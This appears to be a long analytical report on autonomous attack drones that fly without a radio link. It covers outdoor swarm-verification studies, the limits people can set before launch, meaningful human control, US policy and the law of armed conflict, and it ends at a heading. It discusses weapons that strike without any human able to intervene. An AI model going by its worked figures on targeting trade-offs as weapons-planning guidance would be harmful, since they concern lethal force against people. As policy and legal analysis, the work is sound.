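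Researchers can make a simulation more realistic by fitting it to real flights. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) reports outdoor flights of a drone flock in a virtual arena 50 metres across, sometimes with another drone heading for the middle of the flock as an intruder. The team reproduced the same scenarios in a simulation that used the same controller and a flight model based on recorded flights. This calibration works for how a drone accelerates and turns. It would be much harder to calibrate a model of how frightened people run from an explosion, and nobody could ethically stage the experiment.

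Outdoor tests of swarms remain rare. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 research papers on controlling or verifying swarms and multi-robot systems. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% tested more than three drones. Their own project applied a formal method to eight small quadcopters, which made 140 individual outdoor flights.

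About twice a second, each quadcopter calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS error, and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked. To test this, the team ordered all eight to the same point in the air, and they stopped without colliding.

The flights also revealed problems that the mathematics had left out. Each drone received, on average, only about 60% of the messages it should have, a loss that Phillips and colleagues call dangerously high for a safety-critical system. Calculating the box was supposed to take at most 5 milliseconds but took about 15 in the worst cases, because the program started another round of calculation whenever any time remained. The team fixed that after the first flights. Two of the eight drones also had a much wider range of message delays than the others,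 despite identical hardware and software, so testing one drone may not show how others of the same design will behave. The researchers did not establish what caused the difference.

The method can't carry over directly to drones that don't communicate, because each drone needs to know the others' boxes. The drones could instead fly in separate areas, and engineers could try to prove that each stays in its own. To prove that a drone will never strike a civilian vehicle, they would need a mathematical definition of "civilian vehicle" that the drone could apply correctly to its sensor data in every case, and none of these studies attempts that.

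## What can people control after the link is gone?

Once a crew has launched drones without a link, nobody can change what they do. People still control a great deal about the attack, but they have to do it earlier and usually with less information. Verbruggen counts planning, development and certification as opportunities for human control, along with the limits that planners set for each mission. For the ten unconnected drones, the decisions come in roughly this order:

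| Stage | What a person can still change | What that person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Almost everything, including whether the drone has a radio | The intended use, but not the place or the day |
| Testing | The software, the permitted uses, or whether the army accepts the weapon | How the drone behaved in the tests |
| Target profile | Which sensed features count as a target | The enemy's usual equipment, and perhaps what local civilians drive |
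| Area and duration | Where the drones search and when they stop | Maps, images and reports about who is there |
| Number | The most strikes the group can make | How many targets are likely and how many drones may be lost |
| Launch | Whether to go, wait or cancel | The latest images, which may be minutes or hours old |
| Flight | Nothing | Possibly more than at launch, if another aircraft is watching |
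| Strike | Nothing | Whatever an inspection shows afterwards |

The engineers can change almost anything about the drone but don't know the field where it will be used, while the crew may know the field well but can adjust only the settings the engineers provided. Verbruggen compares two US air-defence systems to show how much the users' control can vary. On the navy's Aegis, commanders write specific rules for each new mission, while the army's Patriot lets operators choose between preprogrammed modes. The Patriot therefore reflects its designers' intentions more than its operators'.

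The age of the crew's information matters too. Suppose the crew photographs the area at 9:00, launches at 10:00, and sets the drones to search from 10:10 to 10:40. A strike at the end of the search would rely on a photograph 100 minutes old. Cutting the search to 10 minutes would reduce that to 80 minutes, while keeping the full search but taking a new photograph just before launch would reduce it to 40. If a reconnaissance drone shows a school bus entering the area at 10:15, the crew can't cancel the attack, even if the law requires it to.

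### Limits set before launch

A crew can keep some influence over the flight by setting limits that the drone applies by itself. A boundary, for example, keeps it away from places the planner has ruled out, such as a town next to the search area. Because the drone checks the boundary against its own estimate of its position, a careful planner leaves a margin. If the area is a square 2 kilometres wide and the drone may misjudge its position by 200 metres, the planner must remove a 200-metre strip along every side, which leaves 64% of the ground. The error also tends to grow if the drone navigates by tracking its own movements, so a margin that was wide enough at the start may be too thin by the end. Even a perfectly accurate boundary doesn't protect civilians who enter the area after launch.

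An expiry time limits how much can change before the last strike. If civilian vehicles enter at random, at an average rate of one every 30 minutes, the chance that at least one arrives is about 28% in 10 minutes, 63% in 30 minutes and 86% in an hour. A short search lowers the risk but does not remove it. The limit fails if the drone's clock is wrong. The designer must also decide what an armed drone does when its time runs out, since one that simply lands leaves explosives on the ground.

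A cap on the number of strikes limits the worst case. If each of ten drones can strike only once, the group can't make more than ten strikes, even if the same error affects them all. Without messages between drones, the commander can set this cap only by choosing how many to launch. Ten drones can't follow an order to stop after three trucks, because none of them can count the others' strikes. To guarantee no more than three strikes, the commander has to launch three drones and accept that some may never arrive, and will be tempted to launch more. The cap also applies only to a single launch, so it doesn't limit the total if another crew sends ten more drones an hour later.

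A narrow target profile reduces the number of harmless things that match it, but that number also depends on what is in the area. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for military ones. If the area contains 5 military trucks and 95 civilian ones, the software will match an average of 4.5 military and 1.9 civilian trucks, so about 30% of the matches are civilian. If people fleeing a nearby town bring the number of civilian trucks to 495, about 69% of the matches are civilian, although the software's error rates are the same. Predicting this share therefore requires an estimate of the traffic from someone who knows the area, as well as the 2% error rate, which the manufacturer can measure.

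Designers can also make the drone hold its fire when the software is uncertain. This should prevent many mistakes about half-hidden or unfamiliar objects, as long as the software's confidence is low when it is wrong. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground robot whose software is 95% confident that it has detected an enemy truck. That may be good evidence in conditions like those of its training, but the software might misread every vehicle as a truck in fog, or report 95% confidence when an enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Once the drone has decided not to attack an object, that decision should probably last for the rest of the flight, because each new assessment gives the drone another chance to make a mistake.

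A drone can obey all of these limits and still carry out an attack that nobody wants any more. If a ceasefire starts at 10:20, the ten drones will keep searching for trucks until 10:40.

### What would make the control meaningful?

"Meaningful human control" is a contested term for the standard that people, not machines, must effectively govern the use of force. Verbruggen found that some scholars used it to mean that a person takes part in the decision, some were concerned with the stages at which a person can intervene, and others meant a way to keep people legally or morally responsible. Official wordings also differ. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", while NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

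The campaign group Article 36 made the idea more specific in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), which lists four elements:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.
- Accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
- Timely human judgment and action, with the potential for timely intervention.
- Accountability to a certain standard.

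A drone might have a fixed rule to dive at anything in its area that matches a truck for 30 minutes. The rule is easy to understand, but the crew can't predict which vehicle the drone will hit. The crew's information may be accurate at launch and wrong 20 minutes later. Accountability depends much more on the army and the courts than on the drone.

The drone does worst on the third element. The commander can use judgment about when to launch, but nobody can intervene afterwards. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but that is easier to defend because the shell makes a very short flight to a place that someone has chosen. The drone will spend half an hour choosing among vehicles that no one in the crew has seen.

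The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires its outcomes to be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold that person responsible for its effects.

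One can test tracking by changing a fact that matters to the commander and seeing whether the drone's behaviour changes too. Suppose the commander wants the trucks destroyed because they carry ammunition. If one carries children instead, the commander has a decisive reason not to attack it, but the drone dives anyway, so it fails the condition in any area with mixed traffic. On a remote military road where every truck carries ammunition, the rule would give the right result, but only while that remained true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to people and machines together, so the crew's judgment counts too, but the crew cannot affect the drone after launch.

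The fixed rule does better on tracing, because a commander can understand "dive at anything that matches a truck" and foresee many of its consequences. The image classifier that decides what matches may be much harder to understand. More capable software could strengthen human control in the tracking sense, for instance by recognising ambulances, but weaken it in the tracing sense if nobody could predict what the drone would do in an unfamiliar street.

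### Orders written in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests thinking about command instead of control. Commanders are responsible for forces they don't steer from moment to moment, so perhaps they can also be responsible for machines they can't contact. For periods without contact, she proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

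The document would describe the machine, the conditions it needs and the missions it may carry out. It would also set out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. Before signing it, the commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They could slow down a fast attack to examine each decision, or simulate a swarm many times at high speed to see how much the results vary.

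The main argument for this is that people often decide badly under pressure. A commander who spends a week on the possible cases may judge them better than a tired operator with a few seconds and a blurred image. A directive would also leave a record that investigators could examine after an unlawful strike. Devitt argues that if a particular use is justified, a directive should set out the justification. She doesn't claim that signing one makes a weapon acceptable. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

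Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, have failed to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and real cases are hard to anticipate. When something unexpected happens, relatives and doctors can interpret a patient's directive, but nobody can interpret instructions for a drone without a link. Devitt also argues that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information can't properly take responsibility for what they sign. Careful drafting won't help if the crew's photograph is already out of date.

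Supporters of prior command can also point to mission orders, the goal-only orders that Enloe would like to give drones. Commanders have long given such orders to people who would then be out of contact, and few would say the commanders gave up command by doing so. But soldiers know what the order is for. If they arrive to find the enemy gone and a school open in the building, they can hold fire even though their commander never mentioned a school. They can also refuse an order, and sometimes have a legal duty to do so.

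One of Devitt's own examples supports this objection. At Goose Green, in the 1982 Falklands War, British forces used a detailed plan divided into phases instead of mission orders, and it nearly led to disaster. An advance control directive looks much more like that plan than like mission orders. Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options than orders for people, and she writes that the machine won't be able to deviate from its authorised actions. She sees some advantage in that, because designers can limit a machine to behaviour that the commander has accepted. This limit helps most where few things can go differently from the plan, so a directive is much more likely to be adequate for a torpedo in empty water than for drones over a town.

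*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of written authority further by proposing to register AI systems, including autonomous weapons, under identified legal persons and have software check each system's authority whenever it acts. It also proposes a legal "kill switch" to revoke that authority. A drone without a link could carry the authority it had at launch, but its software could not detect a later revocation.

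### If the link comes back

A jammed link may recover during the mission, but research on how people operate swarms suggests that operators may not regain control when it does. Most of this research concerns units that communicate with each other, and much of it comes from simulations and laboratories, so it applies only partly to drones that don't communicate.

Operators lose track of a swarm when they have too much to follow or when automation leaves them with too little to do. Supervising machines is less tiring than steering them, but Verbruggen notes that it can lead to boredom and loss of attention. Operators who suddenly have to step in need time to work out what is happening, and make more mistakes without it. After a break in contact, they may also have no record of what the drones did during it.

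Suppose ten drones reappear on the screen and the operator needs 20 seconds to assess each one, or 200 seconds for the whole group. If the seventh drone in the queue is 60 seconds from a strike, the operator will get to it too late. Assessing the group as a whole may not help either. Verbruggen reports that operators often judge a swarm by its physical appearance, which does not always show how well it is doing its task.

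The timing of commands also matters. A swarm whose members respond to each other can take a while to settle after an instruction, and a second instruction before then may disrupt it. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". In Verbruggen's example, an operator repeatedly orders a partly split swarm to come together, which can split it further. Waiting is counterintuitive for an operator who can see a problem on the screen, and it may be impossible if a strike is about to happen.

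If drones watch each other, a command to one may change what the others do. Suppose an operator with a link to a group of V2Us turns the red drone away from a crowded market. If the orange drone's software then treats the red one as lost, the orange drone may attack the market instead. Drones that can't sense each other avoid this problem, because a command to one has no direct effect on the rest.

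A single command for every drone to stop is much simpler, since the operator doesn't need to know what each one is doing. But it affects only the drones that receive it, and a drone that is already diving will still come down somewhere. The operator may therefore be able to call off most of the attack well before they can direct it. For anything more complicated, Verbruggen expects operators to choose mostly from "playbooks" of preset tactics, which limit them to responses the designers anticipated.

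### What US policy requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target.

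People have often misread the policy. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote it recalls that many people in the Pentagon thought the 2012 version banned autonomous weapons, while outside campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

The 2023 text requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it can only end the attack, and it will do that only if it detects that it has passed a limit.

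The Department of Defense had a more specific rule on lost communications in 2012. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its link, it could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The rule covered weapons meant to attack only targets chosen by people, so it never applied to drones built to choose their own. The policy section of the 2023 directive does not repeat the rule, although Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new text still lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure.

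The directive also incorporates a principle that calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It isn't clear how a drone without a link could satisfy this. Onboard software could shut the drone down if it detects a fault, but it may not detect one when it has misidentified a bus as a military truck.

The policy section does not ban such a drone outright, but the drone would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among autonomous weapons that use physical force, only certain defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A law reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

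It is also unclear how closely project teams follow the Pentagon's guidance on AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Of ten officials on military AI projects, three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned a 2021 memo rather than Directive 3000.09. Still, monitoring is harder to arrange for a system that has no link.

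The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline in early September, and says this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It is not clear whether the department has issued the new text.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future role for AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services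 Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would make the requirement harder for a future administration to drop, but it would not settle whether judgment exercised entirely before launch is enough.

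## Can such an attack comply with the law of armed conflict?

No treaty in the law of armed conflict has a rule written for drone swarms. The relevant rules apply to all attacks, and most are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Israel are not, but most of the same rules are also part of customary law, which binds all states because states generally follow its rules and accept them as law.

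| Rule | Article | What it requires | Does it bind non-parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51(2), 52 | Attack only combatants and military objectives | Yes (Rules 1 and 7) |
| No indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Aim at a specific military objective, with a weapon that can be aimed at one and whose effects the user can limit | Yes (Rules 11–13) |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Yes (Rule 14) |
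| Protection of those hors de combat | 41 | Do not attack people who have surrendered, are in enemy hands, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves | Yes (Rule 47) |
| Precautions | 57 | Check the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off an attack that proves unlawful | Mostly (Rules 15–21) |
| Weapons review | 36 | Determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Disputed |

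The rule numbers come from a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Some scholars dispute how much of Article 57 has become custom, and lawyers disagree about whether non-parties have a duty to review new weapons.

These rules bind people, so the crew of the ten drones has to apply them before launch to vehicles it has never seen. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that users must make sure every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The paper also limits this duty to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable". This is more workable than the duty taken literally, which would rule out every weapon because pilots and artillery crews also hit the wrong things.

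The ban on indiscriminate attacks is probably the hardest rule for such a weapon to satisfy. The first kind of indiscriminate attack the treaty lists, as Crimes of War's *Art 51* shows, is one "not directed at a specific military objective". The ICRC gives the example of activating an autonomous weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Activating the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it would also be indiscriminate.

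Incidental harm normally means harm to people or things near a military objective. Mistakes that planners expect do not fit that meaning if the drones dive at the civilian objects themselves, as they would in the earlier example where about 30% of the vehicles matching the target profile were civilian. On the ICRC's reasoning that launch is indiscriminate, and a commander cannot justify it by the number of military trucks destroyed or any other military advantage. This seems the better reading at 30%, but neither the treaty nor the ICRC's paper specifies an acceptable error rate.

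### One attack or twenty?

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition leaves open whether launching a group is one attack or each strike is a separate attack, and the answer can change the proportionality assessment.

Suppose a commander sends 20 units against 20 enemy radars, and planners expect each strike to kill an average of 0.3 civilians, or 6 in all. Assessing each strike separately means deciding whether 0.3 expected deaths would be excessive for destroying one radar, while assessing the attack as a whole means deciding whether 6 would be excessive for destroying the network.

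If each radar destroyed adds the same military advantage, judging the strikes separately or together makes little difference, because 6 deaths for 20 radars is the same ratio as 0.3 deaths for one. But neighbouring radars may cover the gap when one is lost, so that destroying one achieves almost nothing while destroying them all lets aircraft through. Each strike might then look excessive by itself even though the operation as a whole does not.

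Judging the attack as a whole can also hide wasteful strikes. Suppose the targets are 20 trucks on a narrow road, and the first 5 wrecks block it. Six expected civilian deaths might seem acceptable for stopping the convoy, but the last 15 strikes account for 4.5 of those deaths and add little military advantage.

A planner must also not compare the harm from one strike with the advantage from all of them. A planner who weighs 0.3 expected deaths against the entire radar network for each of 20 strikes counts the same advantage 20 times.

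According to the ICRC, ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, emphasise the advantage from an attack as a whole, and the US military's law of war manual takes a similar position. The ICRC treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack. It accepts that when strikes are related, as in a concerted attack on an air-defence system, planners may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole. The whole must still be a finite event with defined limits.

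The 20 radars probably meet that test. Twenty drones searching a district for any military vehicle probably don't, because only the launch connects their strikes. In towns, Article 51(5)(a) also prohibits bombarding clearly separate military objectives as if they were one.

The lack of communication can also reduce the military advantage, because several drones may strike the same radar. If each of the 20 drones picks one of the 20 radars at random, they will hit only about 13 different radars on average. If a repeat strike is as dangerous to civilians as a first one, the expected civilian deaths are still 6. A commander who counts on destroying all 20 radars has therefore overstated the advantage, unless the planners assign each drone its own radar.

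Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, since nobody can make the legal assessment later, when a drone picks out a truck. It points out that a 1996 treaty on mines likewise applies several rules when soldiers lay a mine, rather than when someone steps on it. If the attack begins at launch, the duty to call off an unlawful attack also applies during the whole flight.

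### The duty to call off an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they would hit something other than a military objective, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A crew that sees a school bus drive into the search area after launch can't do this if it has no link to the drones.

On a lenient reading, the duty requires only what is feasible. The customary rule includes the word "feasible", though this part of the article does not. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extended only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. A gunner doesn't break the law by failing to stop a shell already in the air when a bus appears, and neither does someone who has fired a missile that can't be recalled. On this reading, the ten drones are legally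 equivalent to slow missiles of that kind, so their crew doesn't breach the duty by failing to stop them.

But Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods, so the decision to use a weapon that can't be recalled can itself be judged. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a commander could have used a drone that a person can stop, and this would have reduced the danger to civilians, the rules may have required the commander to use it.

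The comparison with a missile is also weaker than it looks because, much as with an artillery shell, the crew knows what the missile will hit. But a long-range missile can take a long time to reach its target, so the difference is partly one of degree.

The lenient reading also leaves a loophole, because if the duty arises only when something "becomes apparent", a crew that never watches the area will never have to cancel an attack. Other precautions limit this loophole. The humanitarian organisation Diakonia notes that the parties can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. The ICRC adds that instructions issued before an attack are not enough precaution on their own.

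These rules do not ban weapons without a link. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If jamming would bring down most of the drones that need a radio, a commander could reasonably conclude that a recallable drone was not a feasible alternative. The commander would still have to consider searching for ten minutes instead of thirty, firing a guided shell at a truck that a scout can see, or waiting. An army that left out the radio to save a little money would find that choice much harder to defend.

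The ICRC holds that users need to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, and that a weapon that does not allow this must have an effective way to destroy or disable itself, plus a backup. This goes further than the treaty, which contains no explicit design rule of this kind. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* acknowledges that the practical meaning of these obligations "remains controversial in many cases".

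Warnings raise a similar problem. A crew can warn a village before launching drones, but it can't tell people which road or vehicle to avoid, because it doesn't know. A general warning would be effective only if residents could act on it, for instance by staying off the roads during the half-hour search.

### Three cases

Suppose a navy places three moored weapons far from shipping lanes, each of which releases a torpedo when it detects the sound of a particular class of enemy submarine. A submarine is a military objective by nature, rather than because of its location or current use, so it will almost certainly still be one when the torpedo finds it. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the submarine's signature.

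There are few civilians nearby, so proportionality is usually easy to satisfy. Because the weapons can't communicate, a second one may attack the same submarine, but this will mostly just waste a torpedo. One remaining danger is that a neutral country's submarine could match the target profile, since several navies operate the same class. Russian-built Kilo-class submarines, for example, serve in the navies of India, Iran and Vietnam, among others. The commander therefore has to know whose submarines use those waters and limit how long the weapons stay active. With these precautions, this use is probably lawful even on a strict reading of the law.

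**An armoured column near a village.** Tanks are also military by nature, so distinction is still fairly manageable. Armoured ambulances complicate this, because armies often build them on the same chassis as troop carriers, and Article 21 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977) requires parties to respect and protect medical vehicles. A target profile based only on shape and engine heat may not distinguish ambulances from troop carriers, but one limited to tanks with large guns would avoid most of the problem.

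It is harder to predict where the tanks will be when the drones strike. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones, and planners expect each strike on the open road to kill 0.05 civilians and each strike inside the village to kill 1.05. If the first 15 strikes happen on the road and the last 5 in the village, the expected total is 0.75 + 5.25 = 6 deaths. The average is again 0.3 per strike, but the five village strikes account for nearly all of the expected deaths.

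A crew with a link could call off those five as the column reached the first houses. Without a link, the crew has to set a boundary around the village before launch, with a margin for navigation errors, and accept that some tanks will get through. If the column is 5 kilometres away and moving at 15 kilometres per hour, it will arrive in 20 minutes. A planner who allows a 30-minute search without a boundary therefore can't claim that a strike in the village was unforeseeable.

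The attack could be lawful if it has a boundary, a short search and a narrow target profile. Its lawfulness becomes much more doubtful if civilians are fleeing along the same road as the tanks, because their cars are not lawful targets. The ICRC would prefer to restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present, which might rule out this attack.

In a contested town, the drones look for soldiers. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on their reasons. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a base. If he wants to sell them for profit, he is still protected, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he is a lawful target while he does it. A camera would record the same images in both cases. When there is doubt, Article 50 requires attackers to presume that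 a person is a civilian.

Soldiers can also become protected within seconds by surrendering. Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* bases the ban on attacking people who have surrendered on the lack of any military necessity to target them. Recognising surrender can be hard even for people. The ICRC reports that Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier can surrender to a piloted drone because someone is watching the video, but if nobody is watching, he depends on the designers having built software that recognises the gesture.

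Suppose one drone wounds a soldier and leaves him unconscious in the street. Four minutes later, a second drone matches his shape and body heat to its target profile and dives at him. It has received no message about the first strike, and the crew doesn't know about either strike.

Article 41 protects anyone who can't defend himself because he is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. A pilot who saw this man clearly and struck him anyway would violate the rule. The rule doesn't protect a wounded soldier who keeps shooting.

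On the ICRC's view, the second drone's strike was a new attack, and the man it targeted was a protected person. A lawyer for the commander might argue instead that the launch was one attack, like a salvo of shells in which the second lands on a man already hit by the first. That argument is reasonably strong if the strikes are two seconds apart and both were aimed before anyone was hurt, but it is weak here because the second drone selected the man after he was out of the fight.

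The lawyer might also argue that nobody could have known. Article 41 protects people whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. If the standard were what the drone's software could recognise, worse software would mean less protection for the man. It makes more sense to consider what a reasonable attacker would have seen from that distance, and whether the commander should have expected this kind of strike when deciding to launch.

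In many cases the commander should have expected the drones to strike wounded soldiers. Suppose ten drones strike a group of ten soldiers one after another, and each picks a soldier at random, whether or not he is already hurt. On average, about 3.5 of the ten strikes will fall on someone an earlier drone has hit. Some of those people will be dead and others may still be fighting, but a planner who knows how the drones choose targets can predict that some will be lying wounded.

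Article 40 prohibits conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter. The ICRC argues that anti-personnel weapons that can't recognise surrender or incapacity may violate this rule, particularly in swarms, which can be expected to strike the wounded repeatedly. This argument is stronger for a large group that keeps searching the same streets than for one drone that strikes once. A commander could also object that failing to prevent such deaths is different from fighting on the basis that nobody should survive.

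Separate search areas would stop one drone from striking another's victims, provided that each drone stayed in its own area, but they wouldn't protect a man wounded by artillery an hour earlier. Designers could program the drones to ignore anyone lying still, but soldiers also lie down to take cover or to shoot, and the enemy would soon learn to exploit the rule. An army might therefore be reluctant to include it, even though it would protect the wounded.

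Tighter limits on area and time don't solve the main problem here, unlike in the first two cases. Even if every civilian had left the town, the drones would still have to recognise which soldiers were out of the fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. That judgment seems right for drones that match people to a simple profile and have no link.

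### Reviewing the group as well as the drone

A state could examine one drone, find it lawful, and still launch fifty of them unlawfully. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and sending fifty unconnected drones into one area is arguably a method. Approving one drone therefore shouldn't count as approving the group.

The reviewers would need evidence about effects that a test of one drone can't reveal:

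- How close together the drones may operate before smoke, wreckage or fleeing people change what the later ones detect.
- How often several drones will strike the same object or person, and who is likely to be there after the first strike. People who come to help the wounded are an obvious example.
- Whether one flaw or decoy could mislead the whole group, and how much harm that would do if every drone struck.
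- Whether drones that watch each other behave differently together, as the V2Us reportedly do when one loses sight of another.

The chance of a mistaken strike also grows with the number of drones, because a single drone's mistaken reading is enough to cause one. In a networked group, engineers could require several drones to confirm a target before any of them strikes, though that would help much less if they all shared the same flaw.

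According to the Lieber Institute essay, choosing how a swarm combines its members' readings is a legal decision as well as an engineering one. The essay says reviewers should be able to identify, before the swarm flies, where human judgment enters each mode of operation. For drones that do not communicate, human judgment enters in the design, the settings and the launch.

Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", so a review can allow some uses of a weapon and prohibit others. Reviewers might approve a drone for use against armour in open country, with no more than one drone per square kilometre, but prohibit its use near towns. The ICRC says reviewers must consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so an army that later wanted to send the same drones into a city would need to review them again.

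Modifications can also require a new review if they alter how the weapon functions or what effects it has. If Russia took the radios out of the late-2025 V2U, a drone that operators could previously take over, it removed their ability to stop an attack, even if the recognition software stayed the same. On the ICRC's reasoning, that should have led to a new review. Outsiders can seldom check whether it did, because Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their findings.

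Software that learns during use poses a more basic problem because the drone that strikes may no longer behave like the one the reviewers tested. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly couldn't go through the testing and verification that weapons need before an army may field them. A fixed rule avoids this problem, but reviewers still have to find out how drones behave when a group of them follows it.

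The ICRC also doubts that commanders could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms with emergent behaviour, because predictions about them would rest on probabilities. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful everywhere. But the same reasoning would rule out artillery, whose shells also scatter around their aim point. Gunners can plan for this because they know roughly how far the shells will scatter. The ICRC's argument is much stronger when nobody has reliable figures for how a swarm will behave. It also applies less to drones that neither signal nor sense each other, though they can still affect one another by changing the ground they attack.

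### Is the existing law enough?

Michael Schmitt, a leading American scholar of the law of war, is among those who think the existing rules can govern autonomous weapons. In the 2013 article "Out of the Loop", he and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that these weapons are not unlawful in themselves. A weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful in a remote desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians. On this view, lawyers should judge each use, and a commander exercises human judgment by deciding when and where to launch.

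Some scholars argue that Article 57 requires a certain analysis but not that a human do it, so software might eventually perform it as well as people or better. The ICRC disagrees, and notes that parts of the article address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This debate hardly matters for a cheap drone, because software that only matches shapes to a target profile doesn't assess proportionality, so the crew has to do it.

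The Lieber Institute essay also concludes that the law doesn't need rewriting, but argues that states should apply it earlier, when they choose how a swarm will work. This is a demanding requirement. It would probably rule out sending the drones into the contested town unless the army could show how the drones would recognise the wounded.

The ICRC accepts that existing law imposes strict limits, and says that rigorous weapons reviews should lead states to adopt many of the restrictions it recommends. But it doubts whether users can anticipate and limit the weapons' effects as the law requires, and whether states will agree on what the limits are. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A human attacker might notice the change,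 but the bus will match the same target profile on both journeys.

Governments also still disagreed about whether existing law was adequate or new binding rules were necessary, Anews reported after a United Nations weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026. Both sides accept that the law of armed conflict applies. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, report that many of the differences over how to apply it are much older than autonomous weapons, which merely amplify them. One example is whether to assess an attack as a whole. A new treaty on autonomous weapons might leave that question open, and two states could then still reach different conclusions about the same 20 drones.

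The two positions differ least on the submarine and most on how much uncertainty a commander may accept near civilians. The ICRC's best evidence that general rules may be too weak is the history of landmines. Distinction and proportionality already applied to mines when states added special restrictions in 1980 and 1996. Most states then decided that these were not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The comparison is limited because a mine can kill someone decades after a war, while a drone's battery may last an hour. But a crew that launches a drone to hunt for people, like a soldier laying a mine, does not know who will trigger the weapon.

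## Who is responsible when a strike is unlawful?

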